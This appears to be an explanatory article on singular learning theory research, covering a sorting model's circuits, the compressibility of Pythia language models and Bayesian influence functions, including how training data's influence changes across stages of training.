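The average gap also explains the size of the blocks. Suppose the current number is 10 and the candidates are 12 and 15. The model must attend clearly more to 12 than to 15. The difference in attention is the gap between them, 3, multiplied by the slope, which is how steeply attention falls from one number to the next. Smaller gaps require a steeper slope, which a head can maintain only over a short block. Longer lists therefore produce smaller blocks, because their numbers are closer together, and a wider range of numbers produces larger blocks. In the trained models, the average gap multiplied by the slope was nearly constant.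 On the fitted line, it rises only from about 0.48 to 0.54 as the average gap grows from 2.3 to 18.3. The researchers did not test whether changing the slopes directly would alter which gaps a model sorts best.

When the researchers trained the vocabulary-splitting model further on the narrow-gap lists, it changed to copy-suppression, but training the copy-suppressing model on the original lists did not change it back. Their suggested explanation draws on SLT. The copy-suppressing model had a considerably lower LLC, and they reasoned that a broader basin in the loss landscape would be harder for training to leave. But they had estimated each model's LLC on its own training data and with different sampling settings, so comparing the two models is less reliable than measuring a fall in LLC within one training run. Despite its lower LLC, the copy-suppressing model did much worse on the lists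 it had not trained on.

The project also tested a way of finding developmental stages. Hoogland and colleagues had separated stages by the LLC curve alone. Einar and Jasmina Urdshals also looked at the model's circuits, and wrote that they would otherwise have missed the stage in which the heads overlap. They could examine the circuits because they already knew how the model sorted lists. Researchers rarely have that kind of knowledge about a large language model.

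### Einar Urdshals at Timaeus

By January 2025, Einar Urdshals listed both ERA and Timaeus as his affiliations. How Timaeus recruited him is not public, but its executive director had by then supervised him through a whole project, a much longer trial than the assessment Timaeus later set for contractors.

At Timaeus he moved from a toy model to language models with billions of parameters. He led the experiments for *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which the UK AI Security Institute funded. Lau, who worked at the institute, developed the theory. A model with a low LLC should tolerate coarser rounding of its parameters and so need fewer bits to store. For a model with d parameters, LLC λ and a tolerated rise in loss of ε, the theory gives roughly (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter. The team tested this on Pythia, a family of public language models,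 using models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at different points in training. They rounded the parameters to fewer and fewer allowed values and recorded the smallest number that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98.

Compression thus offers a separate check on LLC estimates for large transformers, though a weaker one than the R² suggests. Both the LLC and the number of values needed rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues got similar curves when they plotted that number against training steps instead. They also left some checkpoints out of the fits. Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave less clear results. When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly followed the LLC, but the curve for the largest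 model flattened late in training. When they removed attention heads, the losses were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

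## The Pivotal project on how the influence of training data changes

Einar Urdshals had studied how a model's structure changes during training. In 2025 Hoogland worked with two Pivotal fellows, Jin Hwa Lee and Matthew Smith, on how training data causes these changes. They wanted to know whether the same example can help a model at one point in training and harm it at another. If so, both the order and the content of the training data would matter for alignment.

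Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. According to the paper's contribution statement, Hoogland conceived the project, developed the theory and led the research. Lee built and analysed a small model that can be solved mathematically, and Smith designed and ran the experiments on language models. Maxwell Adam, of Timaeus and the University of Melbourne, helped set up those experiments and studied how induction heads form. All four wrote the paper. The fellows thus worked on a question their mentor had chosen, but they also brought their own skills. Lee's small model came from research by Andrew Saxe, Lee's PhD supervisor at University College London.

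### The classical influence function

The most direct way to find out what a training example contributes is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. Doing this for every example in a large dataset would take too much compute. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect from a single trained model.

Give example i a weight βᵢ in the total loss. The weight is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the example. Let φ be the behaviour of interest, such as the loss on a test question. The influence of example i is the rate at which φ changes as βᵢ rises:

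IF(i, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the example, and the two gradients measure how fast ℓᵢ and φ change with each parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves. Giving an example more weight pushes the parameters towards values that fit it better. They move further where the loss curves less, so the formula divides by the curvature.

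The formula requires dividing by the curvature of the loss, but in a neural network this is zero in some directions. If the loss is w⁴, for example, its second derivative at the minimum is 0. The curvature is also zero in directions that have no effect on the loss. Like the definition of the LLC, the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum.

Researchers usually add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, a step called dampening. They also have to approximate the Hessian, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. EK-FAC, a standard method, treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices. This makes the inverse practical to compute but introduces an error that more data cannot remove.

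### The Bayesian influence function

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided the inverse in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. Hoogland conceived and led this project too. Philipp Kreer, who led the experiments, also held a Pivotal fellowship. Wilson Wu of the University of Colorado Boulder wrote the first retraining experiments. The acknowledgements mention no fellowship for Wu, so Wu took part as a collaborator.

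The Bayesian influence function (BIF) uses the same kind of random draws as the LLC estimator. Instead of asking how φ changes at one parameter setting, it gives the change in the average of φ over many settings near the trained model:

BIF(i, φ) = dE[φ]/dβᵢ = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

When βᵢ rises, settings with a low loss on example i become more likely. If φ is also low at those settings, its average falls.

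Suppose three draws give losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on a training example, and 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 on a test question. The deviations from the averages are −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for the example and −0.2, 0 and 0.2 for the question. Their products add to 0.04, and dividing by 2 (one less than the number of draws) gives a covariance of 0.02. The BIF is therefore −0.02. Raising the example's weight from 1 to 1.1 would lower the average loss on the question by about 0.002, so the example helps. If the losses on the question were in the opposite order, the BIF would be +0.02 and the example would do harm. Real estimates use hundreds or thousands of draws. Researchers often divide by the spread of both losses, which gives a score between −1 and 1.

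For a regular model with plenty of data, the BIF is almost the same as the classical influence function. The strength γ of the tether that keeps the draws near the trained model then acts as the dampening constant, so the BIF still depends on a constant that the researcher has to choose.

### Accuracy and cost compared with EK-FAC

To test accuracy, Kreer and colleagues retrained an image classifier with about 2 million parameters 100 times on random subsets of its data. They then measured the rank correlation between the losses each method predicted and the actual losses on 10,000 test images. The BIF did slightly better than EK-FAC on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. Both beat two methods that require less computation. But the scores varied considerably when they repeated the whole experiment with different random seeds.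 They concluded that either the test is unreliable or influence functions do not fully capture what happens when examples are removed.

The BIF did worse on language. The team fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, on random halves of a set of Wikipedia text. The BIF scored 0.11 with the best settings from a wide search over sampling settings, while EK-FAC scored 0.22. Even a method that compares gradients and ignores curvature scored 0.20. Kreer and colleagues attributed the BIF's result to the difficulty of sampling from language models and expected better samplers to close the gap.

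The BIF's advantage is its speed on large models. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the image classifier, but on the largest language model tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, the BIF was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. That test covered only 400 training sequences and 18 queries. EK-FAC spends most of its time preparing the approximate Hessian, which it can then reuse, so it takes less time per query as the number of queries grows. In *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, Hoogland wrote that the BIF scales better with model size but worse with dataset size. Retraining the larger models would have taken more compute than the team had, so nobody knows how accurate the BIF's estimates were for those models.

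The BIF can also measure the influence of every token on every other token in one set of draws. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". The Pivotal project relied on this and on the BIF being defined at any point in training.

### Why influence should change

Lee and colleagues derived their prediction from the Bayesian account of phase transitions. Suppose a learner is moving from solution U to solution V, and gives them probabilities p and 1 − p. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then has two parts. One is the average covariance within each solution. The other comes from the difference between the solutions:

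p(1 − p) × (difference in ℓᵢ) × (difference in ℓⱼ)

This second part is largest when p is one half, and it vanishes before and after the transition. It is also largest for the examples on which U and V differ most, so a peak in influence could identify the data that characterise a transition.

In a hypothetical example, the influence of i on j is −0.1 within either solution, which means i helps j. Moving from U to V lowers the loss on i by 1 and raises the loss on j by 1. Halfway through the transition, the second part of the covariance is 0.25 × (−1) × 1 = −0.25, which adds 0.25 to the influence. The total is +0.15, so i now harms j. After the transition, the influence returns to −0.1. The influence could also change sign permanently if the covariance within V differed from the covariance within U.

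The derivation requires draws from both solutions, but the experiments kept the draws near one saved copy of the model and may have sampled only one solution. Lee and colleagues regard the missing link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as the main gap in their theory.

### A network that learns categories

Lee first tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units. The network learned the features of eight living things, such as a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Saxe and his colleagues had already shown that such a network learns broad categories first. It separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

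The strength a(t) with which the network has learned one of these distinctions follows an exact formula:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here s measures how much of the structure in the data the distinction explains, a₀ is its initial strength, and τ sets the time scale. The strength stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly inversely proportional to s, which is why the broad distinctions come first. Lee used the formula to calculate how the influence of each example changes over time.

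While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn the sparrow, since both are animals. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made the sparrow harder to learn. This harmful influence peaked as the network's internal representations of mammals and birds split apart.

The BIF, the exact calculation and retraining without the dog all gave similar curves. The researchers had chosen the BIF's sampling settings to match the retraining results, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than it seems. The exact calculation needs no sampling, so its agreement doesn't have this problem.

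They then removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times. Removing it around pass 3,000 most harmed the network's learning of the cat, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped most. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier. This is good evidence that timing matters in this network. It is weaker evidence for SLT as the explanation, because the formula for the stages is derived from gradient descent with small starting weights and doesn't use SLT.

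### Experiments on language models

Smith's experiments used saved copies of Pythia-14M from different points in training. Following Baker and colleagues, the team sorted tokens into classes by their role in the text: parts of words, ends of words, formatting, opening and closing delimiters such as brackets, and tokens that complete a pattern seen earlier. They measured the influence between tokens in 600 sequences and averaged it for each pair of classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens.

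Tokens that complete a pattern began to help one another after about 128 training steps. The effect grew until about step 30,000 and then weakened, in line with an earlier study of when Pythia models form induction circuits. Opening and closing delimiters helped each other very early in training, but soon began to harm each other as the model learned to tell them apart. By the end of training, the 30 tokens with the most influence on a given token predicted its class better than chance for every class.

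The BIF had done poorly at predicting the results of fine-tuning this same model. Averages over many tokens may be more reliable than the scores in that test, but the curves alone are not strong evidence that the data had these effects.

The public checkpoints of Pythia-14M were too far apart to show the induction circuit forming, so the team trained the model again and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. The influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply as the induction heads formed, while the influence between the other parts stayed low. The heads' induction score, a standard measure of how strongly they copy earlier patterns, began to rise slightly before the influence did. In this case the BIF confirmed a change that a simpler measure had already detected, though researchers can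 use that measure only if they know which structure to look for.

The most direct test used transformers with 3 million parameters, each trained for 15,000 steps. The researchers multiplied the loss on pattern-completing tokens by four for 500 steps and varied when those steps occurred. All the models started with the same weights and were trained on the same data in the same order.

| Start of the extra weight | Effect on the induction heads |
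|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Formed late or failed to form stably |
| Step 2,000 | Formed much as in the unmodified model |
| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Formed faster, as early as step 5,000 |

In the unmodified model, the heads formed at about step 7,000. The extra weight hurt when the BIF between pattern-completing tokens was relatively high and helped once the BIF was falling quickly. At least in this model, then, extra practice on a pattern can delay learning if it comes too early. Every run began from the same weights, so the experiment does not show how much the result depends on them. It also does not show that the BIF is a better guide to timing than the induction score.

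### Related research and what the fellows did next

Other researchers had already found that influence depends on time. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2025) reported distinct phases, with examples from early and late in training affecting the final model most. Lee and colleagues added that influence can change sign and that its changes are linked to developmental stages. They pointed out that some existing methods add up an example's influence over all of training. If an example helps early and harms later, the two effects could cancel, making the example appear to have had little effect.

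*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), by a different team, traced induction heads to individual training examples and used altered data to make circuits form faster in models of several sizes. This supports the broader idea that well-chosen data can speed up a circuit's formation. The paper did not test whether the same data can also slow it down, and no other group appears to have repeated the timing experiment.

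Lee and colleagues also left open how influential examples change a model's internal parts, because the BIF measures only their effect on losses. Kreer and colleagues listed the same question among the BIF's limits in their conference slides. They also listed the choice of sampling settings and the maximum scale so far, about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

ICLR published both papers in 2026, according to ML Anthology's *Hoogland, Jesse*. Lee's CV lists Lee as a PhD student in August 2025, and Lee had another paper at ICLR 2026 with Saxe's group. Lee was already an experienced researcher before the fellowship, with a joint first-author paper in *Nature* in 2023, so the project was more an introduction to SLT than a first training in research.

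Smith listed no institutional affiliation on the paper. He is probably the Matthew J. A. Smith who published on reinforcement learning in 2022 and 2023, but there is no public record of what he did after the fellowship. Kreer listed Timaeus and the Technical University of Munich as affiliations. Pivotal's recruitment post from late 2025, *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London*, listed Timaeus among the organisations where its alumni had gone to work, but did not name the alumni.
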